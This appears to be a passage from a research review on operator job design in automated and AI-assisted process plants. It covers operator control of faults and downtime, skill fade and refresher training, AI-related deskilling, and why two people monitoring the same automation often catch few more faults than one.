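Neither downtime nor the operators' ratings measures the total hours of oversight work. The operators took over tasks from engineers and needed time to learn them. Whether the company's total burden fell depends on how many hours the engineers saved and how they used them. An engineer with fewer minor faults to clear could cover more machines, train operators or redesign a part that keeps failing, and each would affect the total differently.

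### Why unpredictable machines gained most

A person at the machine has an advantage when faults are unpredictable. She has seen what happened just before the stoppage, including small things she might not think to mention to an engineer. That knowledge is less useful if the same fault occurs every week, because an engineer can write a procedure for it or remove the cause.

Part of the pattern could also arise because machines with more downtime have more hours to recover. If one machine stands idle for ten hours a week and another for one hour, and operator control cuts downtime by 30% on both, the first gains three hours and the second only 18 minutes, although the redesign worked equally well on both. A larger gain in hours on high-variance machines is therefore weaker evidence than a larger percentage cut in downtime.

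Later work on other jobs supports the idea that uncertainty matters. In *Production Uncertainty as a Contextual Moderator of Employee Reactions to Job Design*, Wright and Cordery (1999) studied wastewater treatment operators, whose work is much closer to that of a refinery or gas plant than assembly work is. They defined production uncertainty as the degree to which a qualified person meets unexpected problems on the job, and found that it influenced the relationship between operators' control over their work and their feelings about it. The study examined those feelings, not plant downtime.

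Wall, Cordery and Clegg, two of them leading Sheffield researchers, argued in *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty* (2002) that there were already strong grounds for doubting that empowerment improves performance everywhere. Empowerment here means transferring decisions to the people who do the work. They argued that its value depends on how uncertain the operation is. This suggests that a unit with a changeable feed and many unfamiliar faults would gain more from broad roles than a steady unit whose few faults have written procedures.

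### Less waiting or fewer faults

In a 1991 follow-up to the assembly-machine study, Paul Jackson and Toby Wall set out to distinguish two ways operator control could reduce downtime. The first is logistical. An operator who can fix a fault doesn't have to wait for a specialist, so each stoppage should be shorter, but the number of stoppages should stay the same. The second is based on skill. An operator who understands the machine can use what she already knows, and what she learns from dealing with faults, to prevent some of them, so the number of stoppages should fall.

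Total downtime doesn't show whether operators are fixing faults faster or preventing them, because it is the number of stoppages multiplied by their average length. For example, suppose a machine stops ten times a week, eight times for minor faults that take five minutes to fix and twice for major faults that take 55 minutes. Under specialist control, every repair begins after a 15-minute wait. The operator might learn to fix minor faults herself without waiting, to prevent six of the eight, or to do both. In all three cases, major faults still need the specialist.

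| | Stoppages a week | Average length | Total downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist control | 10 | 30 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Operator fixes minor faults without waiting | 10 | 18 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Operator prevents six minor faults, specialist fixes the rest | 4 | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Operator does both | 4 | 37.5 minutes | 150 minutes |

The second and third rows have the same total but differ in the number of stoppages. Jackson and Wall made this kind of comparison and found clear support for the skill-based explanation. Operator control of these machines helped mainly by reducing the number of faults, so stationing an engineer beside the machines would have helped much less.

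In the last row, the operator fixes the remaining minor faults 15 minutes sooner than before, yet the average stoppage rises from 30 minutes under specialist control to 37.5 minutes. Because she has prevented minor faults, major ones make up a larger share of the remaining stoppages. An analyst who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that she had not become any quicker to respond. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to compare stoppages of the same type. Strong evidence for prevention therefore doesn't by itself rule out a benefit from shorter waits.

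This distinction affects the oversight burden because prevention removes work, while a quicker response mainly transfers it. In the second row, the operator takes over 40 minutes of repair a week from the specialist, and the company avoids the waiting and the hand-offs. In the third row, 30 minutes of repair disappear. However, someone has to clean, adjust and inspect the machine to prevent stoppages, and no record of stoppages includes that time. If the operator needs an hour a week to prevent six five-minute repairs, the total hours of work go up even though the machine produces more.

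Jackson and Wall also saw a new role for technical specialists. Given the evidence for prevention, it would be sensible for specialists to teach operators how faults begin and to keep working on the faults that operators can't prevent or repair.

### A robot line before and after a change in pay

*Operator work design and robotics system performance* (Wall, Jackson and Davids, 1992) came about by chance, when a company introduced a new payment system on a robotics line and the operators responded by taking more responsibility for managing faults. The researchers had data on 101 shifts before the change and 127 after it, so they could follow the effect as it developed.

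The share of time the robot line was running rose progressively. As the researchers had predicted, the first gains came from quicker responses, which reduced downtime per incident. Later gains came when the operators began to prevent faults. Both explanations from the previous year were therefore right for the robot line, one after the other, whereas the assembly-machine data had clearly supported prevention.

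Several differences between the workplaces could account for this, most likely what the operators knew at the start. Jackson and Wall's skill explanation covered both existing and newly acquired knowledge, and the two take effect at different speeds. An operator who has watched a machine for years may know that a worn guide will soon cause a jam, but under specialist control she isn't allowed to touch it. Once she has permission, she can prevent the jam that same day. An operator who doesn't know what causes the jams has to clear a number of them before she learns, and until then she can help only by clearing them quickly. If the assembly-machine operators already had much of the necessary knowledge and the robot operators had to acquire it, each group would have shown the pattern the researchers found.

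The time saved by operator control also depends on how long the wait for help was before. If engineers usually reached the assembly machines within a minute or two, operator control could have saved little time there. Waits may have been longer on the robot line because specialists were further away or busier.

Pay could also have influenced the order. Operators who are paid for output benefit immediately from restarting a stopped line, while the reward for preventing a future fault is distant and uncertain. They might well turn to prevention only once they could no longer get faster at repairs.

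The effects of different skills on downtime also need to be compared cautiously, because the size of each measured effect depends arithmetically on which skill the operator learns first. On the invented machine, if the operator first learns to fix minor faults without waiting, downtime drops from 300 minutes to 180, and when she later learns to prevent six of them, it drops by only another 30. If she learns prevention first, it saves 120 minutes and the quicker response saves 30. Downtime ends up the same in both cases, but the skill she learns first appears four times as important. If researchers find a large effect of prevention at one site and a large early effect of quick response at another, the operators may therefore have learned the same two skills in a different order.

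Two studies at two workplaces can't settle which of these explanations is right. Judging by the robot line, though, a manager who evaluates a similar change after a few weeks may see only quicker repairs, decide that an extra technician would have achieved the same thing, and cancel the change before the operators have learned to prevent problems.

### Pay, samples and other causes

The payment system is the biggest obstacle to attributing the 1992 result to broader roles. Wall, Jackson and Davids thought it prompted operators to take on fault management, but better incentives could also have made them work harder at their existing tasks, such as by watching the line more closely or calling for help sooner. The timing is some evidence against this, because extra effort should show up quickly and then level off, whereas the gains from prevention appeared later, as they would if operators were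 learning. Still, the money may have motivated them to learn. A clean test would need four similar lines, one with new pay, one with new responsibilities, one with both and one with neither. The assembly-machine study is better evidence on responsibility itself because the job redesign was the change under study.

The samples were small. Although 228 shifts may look like a lot of data, they all came from one line, and neighbouring shifts tend to resemble each other because a worn part that causes trouble on Monday often causes trouble on Tuesday. If *r* is the correlation between one shift's downtime and the next, and the correlation fades steadily over later shifts, a standard approximation gives the number of independent shifts that would carry the same information about the average:

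effective number of shifts = number of shifts × (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 101 shifts before the change provide about as much information as 34 independent shifts, and the 127 after it about as much as 42. That is enough to detect a substantial change on that line, but measuring how much results vary between lines would require data from more lines.

Automated lines also tend to improve with age as engineers remove early defects, so steady improvement after a change in roles is hard to distinguish from improvement that would have happened anyway. The comparison between machines in the 1990 study helps to separate the two, because a general improvement in the factory should have helped predictable machines too. It does so only partly, since the machines with the most faults had the most room to improve.

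Evidence from more companies suggests the same conclusion but is much less specific. Patterson, West and Wall (2004), in *Integrated manufacturing, empowerment, and company performance*, studied 80 manufacturers and found that the extent of empowerment predicted later company performance. Their measure of empowerment combined richer jobs with better skills, so the result can't be credited to fault handling alone. They also found more empowerment in companies that made greater use of advanced technology together with just-in-time production and quality management, which is evidence against the common fear that such systems inevitably reduce operators to machine minders.

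In at least one clear failure, operators of complex technology were given more responsibility for faults, but performance did not improve as expected. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) attributes this to a lack of suitable feedback.

### From a stopped machine to a running plant

The Sheffield results all concern faults that operators could safely handle. A jammed assembly machine usually stays stopped until someone clears it, and the delay only reduces output, but a distillation column keeps heating while people diagnose the fault. Many repairs also involve pressure, toxic gas or high voltage, and these require qualified technicians and a permit system, however capable the operators are.

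A plant can still give operators much of what the assembly workers gained by letting them diagnose faults, make small adjustments, isolate equipment for repair and look for early signs of wear, while technicians do the hazardous work. This would save some waiting and still allow most of the prevention. On the night shift described earlier, a field operator with time to exercise and inspect the reflux valve might have found it beginning to stick before the control software started to compensate.

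Downtime is also a poor guide to safety. Operators can reduce it by reaching past a guard to free a jam or by restarting a machine without finding out why it stopped, and output-based pay makes both more tempting. In a process plant, operators are sometimes right to shut down a unit for days, but a company that judged them by lost production would count that as a failure. The closest measure to an accident record in these field studies is the miners' absence after accidents, which was about half as high on the composite face. That figure comes from one pair of coal faces, and it reflects how long injured men stayed away as well as how many were hurt.

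The assembly machines and robots followed fixed programs, so an operator could learn which conditions made them fail and often correct those conditions by hand. AI adds a kind of fault that she can't repair herself. If a model recommends poor settings because the feed has changed since its training, she can reject them or report the pattern, but a developer has to retrain the model. At Fadhili the developer was an outside supplier. Even a plant with very broad operator roles will therefore keep some specialist control over faults in the AI.

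Operators also need faults to learn from. An operator whose machine stops ten times a week on her shift sees about 500 stoppages in a working year. If a process unit has one serious fault a month and five crews share the shifts, each crew sees two or three a year. Better automation lowers that number. The later gains on the robot line probably depended on frequent practice. A plant where serious faults are rare would have to replace much of that practice with simulator sessions and reviews of faults that other crews have handled.

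Finally, companies have often broadened roles for reasons that the Sheffield researchers were not testing. In a chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), Toby Wall, Stephen Wood and Desmond Leach cite a survey of 564 British manufacturers in which 72% had introduced some form of empowerment and 23% used it extensively, a share that nearly doubled over the next four years. They give several reasons for the trend, including that companies had cut staff and needed the remaining employees to do more. The assembly-machine operators gained new duties as part of a redesign meant to make the machines run better. An operator who gains the same duties because two colleagues have left may also have more machines to look after and nobody to ask for help, and her employer has no reason to expect from the Sheffield results that she will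 feel less pressure.

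## How role breadth affects operators' skill

Handling faults gives operators practice, so a role that includes it can keep them able to take over from the automation. But a broader role may also spread their practice over more kinds of task. Whether a broader role makes operators more or less skilled depends largely on how often they do each task and whether they find out how well they did it.

### Why better automation demands more skill

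Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails, but taking over requires skills that fade without use.

Some of an operator's skills are manual. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the process swing above and below the target. The experienced operator is better at judging how far to move a control and when, but this judgement deteriorates without practice. After years of monitoring, a formerly expert operator may therefore perform like a beginner. If the process responds oddly, she can't easily tell whether something is broken or she misjudged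 her last adjustment. Correcting her own errors also adds to her workload.

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge of how the process behaves. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge argued that knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching does little without practical exercises. The operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran processes by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system can't prepare this way.

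Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual treatment. They should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but they have had less practice because of automation, and the fault adds to their work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

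The argument applies most strongly to faults that develop slowly enough for a person to respond, in plants that are expensive to shut down. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. A distillation column is slow to shut down, so it needs a skilled operator to handle many of its faults.

The loss of skill may also take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. At Fadhili, AI agents took over work that operators had done by hand, so good results in the first few years would be weak evidence of how well a crew that had never done that work could take it over from the agents.

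### What a monitoring-only role leaves out

A company might try to avoid this loss of skill by having one person watch the automation and call a more experienced colleague when it goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that the colleague also loses the ability to take over unless he keeps practising. If roles are narrow, whoever intervenes therefore needs a way to practise, such as handling faults on other units or working regularly in a simulator.

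Monitoring is also difficult. According to the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely mostly on alarms, and somebody must notice if an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

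Automatic control can also conceal a fault by compensating for it, as the software did with the sticking valve in the night-shift example. The console operator found that fault because she knew how much the flow should change when the valve opens. A person who had never controlled the column might have seen the same two numbers and noticed nothing wrong. Monitoring and intervention thus draw on much of the same knowledge, and a company that separates the two roles can't assume the monitor needs less of it.

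A person monitoring the computer often can't check its decisions one by one, because the company installed it to consider more information and work faster than a person can. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most judge whether the decisions looked acceptable overall, and might be unable to do even that if the company had automated because human judgement was inadequate. Operators at Evonik Oxeno may have the same difficulty with unusual recommendations.

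Bainbridge also described a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. A monitoring job can be very boring and still carry great responsibility, and it offers no chance to develop the abilities that the responsibility requires.

### Learning from faults requires feedback

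The Sheffield operators began to prevent stoppages, which is only indirect evidence that they had learned something. In 2003, Desmond Leach, Toby Wall and Paul Jackson reported on job knowledge itself, finding that operators of complex technology knew more about their jobs after they took on fault-management duties. The less experienced operators learned the most, probably because long-serving operators had already picked up much of this knowledge by watching engineers and the machines. A company with many new recruits can therefore expect more learning from a broader role than a company whose operators have been there for twenty years.

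Giving operators responsibility for faults doesn't always lead them to learn. *Realizing the potential of empowerment*, by the same three researchers, reports that the disappointing case mentioned earlier was remedied by giving operators specific, timely feedback on faults they could correct. Call-outs to engineers then fell, and continued to fall over time. Machine utilisation, the share of time a machine is in use, also rose.

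Machine utilisation rose, which makes it less likely that call-outs fell because operators had become reluctant to ask for help, since neglected faults would eventually have stopped the machines. The operators also reported that they shared more knowledge and were less likely to make expensive mistakes, while their motivation did not change. This suggests that feedback worked mainly by improving what they knew, without harming their well-being.

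A survey of 337 service-company employees, which Wall, Wood and Leach summarise in Cooper and Robertson's volume, is consistent with this. It measured four aspects of empowerment by asking whether employees felt that their work was meaningful, that they were competent, that they could choose how to do their job, and that their actions had an effect. With the other three held constant, only competence was related to supervisors' ratings of performance. But a single survey can't show which came first, and good performers may feel competent because they perform well.

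Feedback is harder to provide in a process plant than on a machine that visibly starts or stays stopped. On the distillation unit, the control engineer added an alarm the day after the valve stuck, while the night crew was asleep. If nobody tells that crew what caused the fault, they will have handled it without learning how to prevent the next one. Operators get even less feedback when software corrects small disturbances without showing what it did.

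### How quickly unused skills fade

Experiments with simulated plants show how much people can forget in a short time. Frank and Kluge (2018) recruited 240 engineering students for three experiments, reported in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, and analysed results from 226. In a two-hour session, each student learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant by setting valves and heaters in the right order and at the right time. They also had to check a tank level every 50 seconds.

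The first experiment used a fixed sequence of 13 steps. In the second, the final steps depended on which of two temperatures crossed a limit. In the third, students carried out two sequences in parallel. A week after training, one group in each experiment practised the start-up four times and could consult the manual. A second group took a test that allowed one attempt, and a third did written exercises about the procedure. The remaining group did nothing. A week later, everyone tried the start-up again without help.

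The table shows the average output of purified gas, in litres, for two of the groups.

| Start-up procedure | No refresher: training | No refresher: two weeks later | Practice: training | Practice: two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Steps depend on temperature | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
| Two sequences in parallel | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

The students forgot somewhat less than these figures indicate, because the training score was each student's best of four attempts, while the later score was a first attempt. This doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since the researchers scored them all the same way.

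Across the three experiments, students who had any kind of refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and practice led to fewer mistakes than the test. But the practice group ran the procedure four times and the test group only once, so the advantage may come from the amount of practice. The refreshers were least reliable when the steps depended on temperature. In that case, the three refresher groups together did not produce significantly more than the group without one, although students who took the test produced about 160 litres and those who did written exercises produced less than one. It seems that a refresher for a procedure with branches needs to have operators carry it out, because answering questions about it isn't enough.

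The experiments also show how loss of skill can interfere with monitoring. In the fixed-sequence experiment, students without a refresher averaged about two tank checks out of a possible three during training, but only a third of a check two weeks later. The practice group's average fell much less, from 1.8 to 1.2. Students struggling to remember the next step probably had little attention left for the tank. An operator who is out of practice on one unit might similarly neglect her other units while restarting it.

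The students were beginners, and a few weeks is much shorter than the years that can pass between serious plant faults. Frank and Kluge expect experience to slow forgetting without preventing it, and note that time spent on the task protects a skill better than years in the job. A console operator with twenty years of service who last started the column by hand six years ago may therefore need a refresher despite her seniority.

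### Evidence of skill loss from AI

The most discussed field evidence that AI erodes skill comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors performing colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced AI assistance and 22.4% of the time afterward.

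If that drop reflects a loss of skill, the loss is large, about a fifth of the original rate. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. It did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, and two related measures of detection did not fall significantly. This makes it weak evidence about doctors, and it is even weaker evidence about plant operators. An operator's skill could decline faster than a doctor's, because the doctors kept handling the instrument themselves, whereas an operator whose plant is run by AI agents may stop making adjustments altogether.

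Some recent research describes the risk to industrial workers' skills but does not measure it. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI as a workplace hazard, warns that when people have little control over a process, their skills may deteriorate and narrow, and they may become less able to detect errors. *Process industry disrupted* reports on fieldwork at two manufacturing plants that were developing AI. Engineers there treated their plant as a technical system to alter continually, while operators had what the researchers call a symbiotic relationship with the production process. Engineers who see the plant this way could easily automate a routine adjustment without realising that operators learn from making it.

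The way people check a model's decisions can also keep them from learning whether their own judgement is better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper on keeping workers skilled enough to replace AI when it fails, cites an analysis of this problem by de Véricourt and Gürkan. For example, an operator who always accepts the recommended steam setting never sees what would have happened with her own.

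### What broad roles cost

An operator with many duties may not perform any of them often enough to stay good at it. We can work out when this happens using the four-unit plant from the first section. Ignoring shifts for now, suppose each unit needs 12 interventions, 12 mechanical repairs and 12 instrument repairs a year. The table shows how much practice each person gets in each hands-on skill, and how many qualifications the company must keep current, including those for monitoring.

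| Arrangement | People | Practice a year in each hands-on skill | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task | 4 | 48 jobs | 4 |
| By unit | 4 | 12 jobs | 16 |
| Two kinds of task each, on all units | 2 | 48 jobs | 4 |
| All kinds of task, on two units each | 2 | 24 jobs | 8 |
| One person for everything | 1 | 48 jobs | 4 |

An operator's practice in a skill equals the number of jobs per unit that require it, multiplied by the operator's span, which is the number of units they cover. Role breadth doesn't affect this directly. Broad roles reduce practice when the company keeps the same number of people and gives each of them fewer units, because several people then share the same kind of job. A single person with every duty gets plenty of practice but has no spare capacity when two units fail together. Shifts reduce practice further because the crews divide the jobs among them. With five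 crews, 48 jobs become about ten per person, and 12 become two or three.

Training time increases with the number of qualifications. If each takes ten hours a year to keep current, dividing the work by task takes 40 hours per crew and dividing it by unit takes 160, or 200 and 800 hours for five crews. New skills can also interfere with old ones. According to the theory that Frank and Kluge use, a trained skill stays in memory but becomes harder to recall when similar procedures compete with it. They also list high task variety as one reason people seldom use some of their skills.

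Specialists develop deeper skill by working on the same equipment in many places. If an instrument failure occurs once in ten years on each unit, an operator with one unit may see it two or three times in her career, even if she is always on duty when it happens. A technician who covers forty units would see it four times a year. Broad roles can't provide that experience, so a plant with multi-skilled operators still needs some specialists for rare and complicated repairs.

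Efficient Plant's *The Fuzzy Side Of Equipment Reliability* (1998), an article for maintenance managers, warned that productivity can suffer when a company cuts maintenance staff and operators' repair work takes time away from operating. In a control room, some of that time would come out of monitoring, and managers might not notice because task logs don't record monitoring.

Broadening a job can mean adding tasks or adding knowledge, and research on office work suggests that the difference matters. In 1991, Michael Campion and Carol McClelland reported that larger clerical jobs at a financial services company brought more satisfaction and better customer service but required more training and skill. In a 1993 follow-up, they separated the two kinds of enlargement. Adding more tasks on the same product had mostly harmful long-term effects, including mental overload and a greater chance of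 error. Requiring clerks to understand the rules and procedures for more products had mostly beneficial effects.

The distinction fits the Sheffield evidence, although clerical errors are usually easier to reverse than errors in a chemical plant, and clerks work with documents that don't change while they think. Assigning a console operator inventory records and permit paperwork broadens her role but teaches her little about the column. Teaching her why its valves stick may improve her monitoring and interventions, even if a technician still does the repairs.

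### Rotation, refreshers and time at the controls

Job rotation, in which people move between jobs on a schedule, gives each person regular practice in several roles and teaches them what colleagues need to know at a hand-off. On the coal faces described earlier, the team that kept rotating did slightly better than the team with fixed jobs. However, the miners' tasks came up every day, and rotation is much less useful for rare events. Suppose an operator rotates weekly through four jobs, each of which produces one serious fault a year. On average, she will meet a given job's fault once in four years, while a permanent holder of that job working the same shifts would meet it every year. She also returns to each job after a three-week gap.

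Refresher training can give operators practice with rare faults. *What should I do now?* reports tests of two short refreshers in the chemical industry. One used virtual reality to rehearse emergencies with 24 trainee technicians, who afterwards made fewer errors and responded faster. The other gave 45 people three workplace sessions on teamwork, after which they used more of the teamwork skills. Both studies were small, but they involved people in the industry and tasks much closer to plant work than the students' simulation.

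Shepherd (1992), writing about training in process plants, argued that a simulator should reproduce the task but need not closely resemble the control panel. Bainbridge thought a primitive simulator was adequate for teaching the basic behavior of a process, but said that operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Shepherd also warned that full-time instructors risk losing up-to-date knowledge of the process, and that plants with low staff turnover can seldom justify employing them. Operators who teach part-time keep their knowledge current, but the plant must cover their shifts.

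Training can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea to training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. For instance, a crew that has rehearsed one emergency many times may apply the same response to a different fault that looks similar at first.

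Operators can also practise on the real plant. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. *Managing the Human Fallback* describes a trade-off in which keeping a worker engaged builds her skill but lowers output whenever she performs worse than the AI. If AI saves a plant 12% of its steam, running by hand for one hour in a twelve-hour shift would cut that saving to about 11%, assuming manual control uses as much steam as it did before the AI. The loss would be larger if the operator were out of practice or the process took a long time to settle after each change. A company can limit the risk by choosing a calm period and leaving the interlocks active, but the operator will then practise only ordinary control and will still need the simulator for faults.

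## Two people checking the same automated work

A company that doubts whether one operator can stay alert may put a second person on the same task. If both people check everything, the total monitoring time doubles and neither has less to do. If they divide the screens, each has half as much to watch, but no fault gets a second look. In several experiments, pairs in which both people were supposed to check everything gradually began to divide the work without agreeing to. Each person checked less, and the pair caught few, if any, more faults than one person working alone.

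### The independence calculation

Suppose that each of two operators misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, so that a fault one operator has missed is no harder than average for the other, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third independent operator would bring the figure down to 0.1%. Engineers use the same reasoning to justify duplicate pumps and sensors. The general formula is:

chance that both miss a fault = chance that the first person misses it × chance that the second person misses it when the first has

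With people, the last term is usually above 10%. Two operators who read the same faulty gauge will make the same mistake. Each may also work less hard than they would alone because they know the other is there, which psychologists call *social loafing*.

The table shows how both problems affect the number of faults missed out of 1,000.

| | Each person misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 100 | 10 |
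| Independent checks, but 40 faults don't show on the displays | 100 | 44 |
| Each person relaxes and misses 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Each person relaxes and misses 32% | 320 | 102 |

In the second row, each operator misses the 40 hidden faults and one in sixteen of the other 960. Each operator still misses 100 faults in total, but the pair misses more than four times as many as before. In the last row, the pair misses slightly more than the 100 faults one careful operator would miss.

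Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that as a crew grows, loafing can eventually make it less reliable than one person. For example, if a lone operator catches 90% of faults and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three operators together catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch only 83%.

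Companies may nevertheless count on the second check. In the conference paper *Check Mate*, safety consultants Watson and Sides write that high-hazard industries sometimes formally claim human checks as safeguards in a safety case, the document used to argue that a plant is safe enough to run. They add that confidence in these checks lacks supporting evidence. If a safety case assumed that 1% of faults would get past both people, when the true figure was 4%, it would underestimate the missed faults by a factor of four.

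### Pairs in a simulated control room

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested 36 people, nearly all students, on a computer task that simulated control-room work at a chemical plant. For 48 minutes, each person ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic, worked valves to replace coolant, and monitored an automatic system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. The system displayed its diagnosis of each chamber, such as a high temperature, and the action it planned to take. Participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking to reveal two measurements, which took time away from their other tasks. The researchers told participants that the system was reliable but not perfect. It never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked it rather than how many failures they caught.

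Some participants worked alone. The others met a partner, who would monitor the same system from a neighbouring desk behind a partition. The researchers told the pairs not to talk and said that only the team's performance counted, so both partners would get credit if either found an error.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner fully checked 85. Each pair covered 125 diagnoses between them. They would have covered about 137 if both partners had checked as many as people working alone and had chosen independently which ones to check. Having a partner cut each person's checking by a quarter, so a pair did 50% more checking than one person but covered only 11% more diagnoses. That increase was not statistically significant, although an experiment this small could easily have missed a real benefit.

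The pairs' advantage came mostly in the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked more as they got used to the task, while people with partners checked slightly less. The two groups reported similar motivation, so a supervisor would probably not have discovered the difference by asking the operators how hard they were trying.

The experiment followed two earlier ones, by Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey in 2007 and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel in 2013. As Cymek and colleagues summarise them, both compared people who believed they were monitoring automation alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. The second group checked significantly less and ran a higher risk of missing a failure. Neither study directly compared a pair's combined performance with one person's, so two people who each checked a little less might still do better than one.

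*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reported two further experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants again monitored and cross-checked it alongside other tasks, alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner were told that only the team's result would count, while others expected feedback on their own performance. Those told that only the team's result would count made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined result was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, so their pairs caught more failures than one person did.

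A 25% drop in each person's detection rate can cancel out the benefit of adding a second person. If an operator working alone finds 90% of failures, each partner finds 67.5% after the drop. Even if their misses are independent, together they find about 89%. Without the drop, they would find 99%.

### Checking after a robot

The first checker is often a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) analysed how 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window, which participants moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. One group worked alone. The other group believed a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw red marks on the defects it had supposedly found. Every defect was marked during the first three-quarters of the session, but five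 were left unmarked in the last quarter.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average and missed about 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture and took about the same time, roughly 19 seconds a picture at first and 11 by the end. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task.

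The researchers attribute this to the second group looking at the boards without fully attending to them. Attending to an item also involves comparing it with what should be there and noticing a mismatch. After as little as an hour of practice, people can move the window by routine while comparing very little. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people opened information that would have revealed an automated assistant's error, missed the error, and had no idea what the information had been. In another study, most pilots looked at the display that showed the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

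This is a problem for any company that uses activity logs as evidence of oversight. On the distillation unit described earlier, a log could show that the console operator opened the right screen every ten minutes, even if she never noticed that the flow didn't match the valve position.

The circuit-board result is less certain than the control-room results. The reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent only with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The experiment also doesn't establish that sharing the task caused the difference. People working alone had been finding defects throughout, whereas those working after the robot had seen 240 pictures with no unmarked defects. People tend to miss things they rarely find, even when they work alone, so the robot group might have missed more simply because unmarked defects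 were rare.

The robot was still useful. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the average person checking after it found 3.3 of the remaining five, for a total of about 98% if nobody removed a correct mark. People working alone found about 80% over the whole session. A company that wants to find more defects should therefore use the robot, but it shouldn't expect the person checking to catch the robot's mistakes as reliably as someone who inspects every board without it.

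### Tasks where pairs did better

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies outside healthcare and found no evidence that two people detect errors better than one. It identified only nine studies, three of them on chemical manufacturing tasks. Later experiments suggest that this conclusion was too pessimistic.

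In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to find the letter E in noisy images that imitated breast X-rays. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked, and neither inspector loafed. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone, and took about twice as much time in total. They also raised more false alarms, though only three in 320 images on average.

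In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors, but they didn't search significantly less than people working alone. When the marks stopped appearing in the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%.

The difference from the control-room experiments is partly arithmetic. A person working alone on the X-ray task missed 60% of the targets, which left many for a second person to find. The pair would have done worse than one person only if each partner's detection rate had fallen from 40% to below 23%. When a lone operator catches 90%, a fall to 68% is enough to make the pair worse. A second monitor is therefore more useful for faults that are hard to see than for faults that one attentive person nearly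 always catches.

Competing tasks may also encourage loafing. The X-ray inspectors had nothing else to do, while participants in the control-room simulation could use the time they saved on monitoring to order chemicals and change coolant. A console operator's job is more like the simulation. Cymek describes two 2022 experiments, also based on chemical production, in which people checked product quality while doing other tasks. Second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results cut their own checking substantially, but those who couldn't see the results did not. Pairs caught more defects than individuals in both experiments.

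Recent work supports keeping the two checks separate, although it doesn't directly replicate the loafing experiments. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The study compared two kinds of pair, so it provides little evidence on whether either would outperform one person.

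### Short experiments and long shifts

Nearly all this evidence comes from students or other volunteers who worked for an hour or so with partners they barely knew. Loafing could be worse in a real plant. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers who ran the robot experiment say that motivation tends to drop much more during longer shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback. Laboratory participants also know they are being studied, which probably makes them try harder.

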